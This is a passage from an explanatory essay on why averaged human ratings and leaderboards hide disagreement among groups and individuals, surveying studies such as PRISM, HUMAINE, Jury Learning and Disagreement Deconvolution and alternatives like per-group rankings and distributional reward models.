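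An example with invented numbers shows why better statistics can't fix this. Suppose information about the grant takes one point of benefit from each of the well-off 80% and gives twenty points to each of the poorer 20%. Including it adds an average of 3.2 points per user (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1), but it loses the vote by 80% to 20%. If the poorer students gained only two points each, including it would do more harm than good on average, but the vote would be the same. No calculation based on the votes alone can therefore distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

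They also found conditions under which the scores do rank options by average benefit. Roughly, this happens when people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every option. The condition fails when one option divides people much more than another, as crude jokes or financial aid might. Giving strong feelings less weight is not always wrong, and the researchers warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

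### How rankings change with the people asked

The examples matter in practice only if real groups of people prefer different models. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences in their dataset of rated chatbot conversations. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The researchers asked them to discuss their values, controversial subjects and anything else they liked. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

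Some models' ranks changed considerably from one region to another. Compared with their overall ranks, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, Llama-7b was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral-7b was seven places higher in Africa. Performance also varied by topic. Zephyr-7b, a small model, did well on controversial topics but not when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

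Part of the regional variation is probably noise. Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on 100 people were unreliable, and with 1,500 participants spread around the world, each region has few. The models are also long out of date, and the researchers had instructed them to answer in 50 words or fewer.

The same study simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Groups made up only of men tended to choose models that were worse for everyone else. A panel of 100 white Americans apparently chose better for Americans as a whole than a representative panel of 100 did, but worse for Americans who were not white. A developer who checked only the overall average would have picked the all-white panel and missed that harm.

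No single model could have given most people their favourite answer. Even the most popular model among American participants had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared beside three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models and far more people. They work for Prolific, which recruits participants for online research and would benefit if developers paid for more representative samples. Their project, HUMAINE, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then judged which was better overall and on four specific qualities.

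Age divided people the most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's magistral-medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34, fifth among Americans over 55 and tenth among Britons over 55. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and did best with older people.

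Many of the lower-ranked models had almost the same score, so small random differences could shift them by several places. Such differences are less likely to explain why age mattered more than ethnicity or politics, because the researchers collected similar numbers of comparisons from all 22 groups.

HUMAINE's results are also a reason for caution about using group rankings to measure harm. Participants called a tie in 10% of their overall judgments, but in 65% of those on "trust, ethics and safety". Petrova and colleagues suggest either that ordinary conversations seldom raise these issues or that the models were equally safe. Either way, recruiting more varied participants doesn't help much if they never see the models in situations where safety matters.

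### Differences between individuals

People of the same age and background also differ in what they prefer. In a study of how accuracy and style affect Arena votes, Fradkin and colleagues estimated that a typical voter would choose an answer with a table over an otherwise identical one 54% of the time, but that 42% of users prefer the answer without the table. They also estimated that 46% of users dislike emoji and 9% prefer shorter answers.

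The researchers then simulated users with these tastes and let them choose among ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best for the average user, but it was not the best model for 53% of users. A service that used each person's tastes to pick from ten finished answers would beat Gemini's answer 65% of the time, compared with 54% for a service that used only the prompt.

These results come from simulated people. The researchers could not follow individuals over time in the vote records, so some of the apparent differences between people may reflect one person wanting a table one day and a single sentence the next. Still, the estimates suggest that the top model on a leaderboard is the wrong choice for about half of the leaderboard's readers, even if every vote is sincere and careful.

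Votes also can't reveal a preference for something that none of the answers offers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If both models give secular replies, a religious voter has to choose between them, and the vote will look like support for secular advice.

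Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday prompts, three of which the researchers selected to reflect different values. People's choices varied widely within every country. But nearly all of the 21 models tested in English leaned towards secular values and individual freedom, and away from tradition and security. Their answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

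When the researchers drew four ordinary answers from a model, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. When they asked the model for four answers that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single prompt.

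### Publishing the spread, or a ranking for each group

The simplest alternative to an average is to publish the spread of ratings. Several people judge the same answer, and the evaluator reports, for example, that eight found it acceptable and two found it toxic. With ten ratings per answer, the same budget covers a tenth as many answers as it would with one. The spread also doesn't show who the two were, and a website still has to decide whether to remove the answer.

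A reward model can also predict a spread of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on hh-rlhf, a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The training data did not record which aim each rater had followed. An ordinary reward model gave each answer a single score, while the new kind gave a range of possible scores, which was wide when the two aims conflicted.

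The researchers tested these models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The ordinary reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one 25% of the time. When the researchers judged answers by the low end of the predicted range, the best version did so 13% of the time. That version was slightly less accurate than the ordinary model at predicting which ordinary answers raters found more helpful (66% against 68%). Taking the low end means avoiding answers that some raters would strongly dislike, which a single average can't do.

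Ranking models separately for each group shows which groups disagree, but each ranking is less certain because it uses fewer votes. If model A wins 60% of 1,000 votes against model B, its lead is probably between 49 and 93 points. If those votes are split equally among ten groups, each group has only 100. In a group where A also wins 60%, its lead could be anywhere from 3 to 144 points. Many of the differences between ten such rankings would therefore be noise.

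HUMAINE reduces this problem by letting groups share information. Its formula for how much a particular person is likely to value a model is:

score for this person = overall score + (age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment) / √3

The calculation estimates the overall score from everyone's votes and adjusts it for each group, keeping the adjustment small unless that group's votes provide good evidence for a larger one. As a result, a small group with truly unusual preferences will look more like everyone else than it is. Adding the adjustments together also assumes that being over 55, for example, changes a Black person's preferences in the same way as a white person's.

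### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed that whoever runs a toxicity detector should decide openly whose judgment it follows. They used the toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues had collected. The method works as follows:

1. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would judge a new comment, from the comment's text, the rater's earlier ratings and the groups they belong to.
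2. The person running the detector fills the seats on a jury, usually twelve, by specifying characteristics such as gender, race or politics.
3. The software picks matching raters at random, predicts each one's rating and takes the average.
4. It repeats this with 100 different juries of the same composition, reports the middle result and shows how often other juries disagreed.

In the earlier example, suppose the two insulted raters gave the remark a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4 and the other eight gave it a 0. The average is 0.6, below the study's threshold of 1 for a toxic comment. If each group voted as before, a jury of 12 with six seats for the insulted group would average 1.5 and call the remark toxic.

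Jury learning's predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary detector that makes the same prediction for every rater. The ordinary detector was least accurate for Black raters, with an average error of 1.12, which jury learning reduced to 0.65. Predictions based only on a rater's groups had an average error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individual raters.

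Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original pool of raters. These juries reversed about 14% of the ordinary detector's decisions, mostly on comments that people had already disagreed about.

Someone has to choose the jury, and in close cases that choice decides the verdict. In the example, the jury would call the remark toxic if the insulted group had four seats, but not if it had three. The researchers acknowledge that a person who picks racist jurors will get a racist toxicity detector. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that people can challenge it. They also warn that a company could use the jury to avoid blame for its own policy.

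Small groups are a problem here too. The test data included only 54 conservative Hispanic men, and the researchers had to drop about 4% of the jurors moderators requested because too few raters matched the description. Collecting more personal details would help, but some, such as sexual orientation, are private and could leak. The jurors are also only predictions, so a real person who shares a juror's characteristics never sees the comment and can't explain an objection or change their mind.

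### Separating opinions from slips

Taking a minority seriously doesn't require treating every stray rating as an opinion. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, developed a way to estimate how much disagreement would remain if everybody gave the answer they would give most often. It begins by showing some raters the same item twice. If a rater has a chance p of slipping each time, and r is the share of repeated items on which raters contradict themselves, then:

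r = 2p(1 − p)

Suppose raters contradict themselves on 18% of repeated comments. Then p is 10%, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The next step removes the expected slips from the ratings of a comment. For a yes-or-no question, the formula is:

share who really think it toxic = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

If 30% of raters called the comment toxic, the corrected share is (0.3 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 25%. If only 10% did, the corrected share is zero, and slips could explain all the toxic ratings. The researchers then compare the detector's decision with each person's corrected opinion instead of the majority label. In the 30% case, a detector that calls the comment harmless is scored as agreeing with 75% of people, whereas the usual method would mark it correct.

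Accounting for sincere disagreement among raters makes toxicity detectors look much worse. On a well-known set of comments, the best detectors had scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After the correction, even a hypothetical detector that always agreed with the majority would score only 0.73, because so many people sincerely disagree with the majority. The correction changed little for tasks such as recognising objects in photographs.

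An arena could apply the first step by occasionally showing people a pair of answers they have already judged. But the method can't show whose opinion should prevail or whether a consistent opinion is true.

### Facts and groups

That last limit matters most for accuracy. If most voters over 55 thought the Suez Canal opened in 1859, a ranking for their age group might favour a model that agreed with them, even though the canal opened in 1869. A separate ranking can reveal that some people miss certain errors more often, but it doesn't make those errors correct for them.

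Matching models to individual tastes carries a related risk. In the simulation by Fradkin and colleagues, users got answers they liked better, but from models that averaged 63 on an index of ability, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Someone who gives accuracy no weight would be especially exposed to this risk and might never notice it.

The line between fact and preference isn't always clear. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources for every claim, some wanted expert opinions, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. A model can satisfy one of these wishes better than another without getting any facts wrong, so people who all want the truth may reasonably prefer different models.

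Sometimes a group also knows more about the facts. Speakers of African American English know whether a phrase in their dialect is an insult, and a doctor is more likely than most people to spot a dangerous dose. Their knowledge is a good reason to give their judgments extra weight on those questions, and an evaluator can check it with questions whose answers are established.
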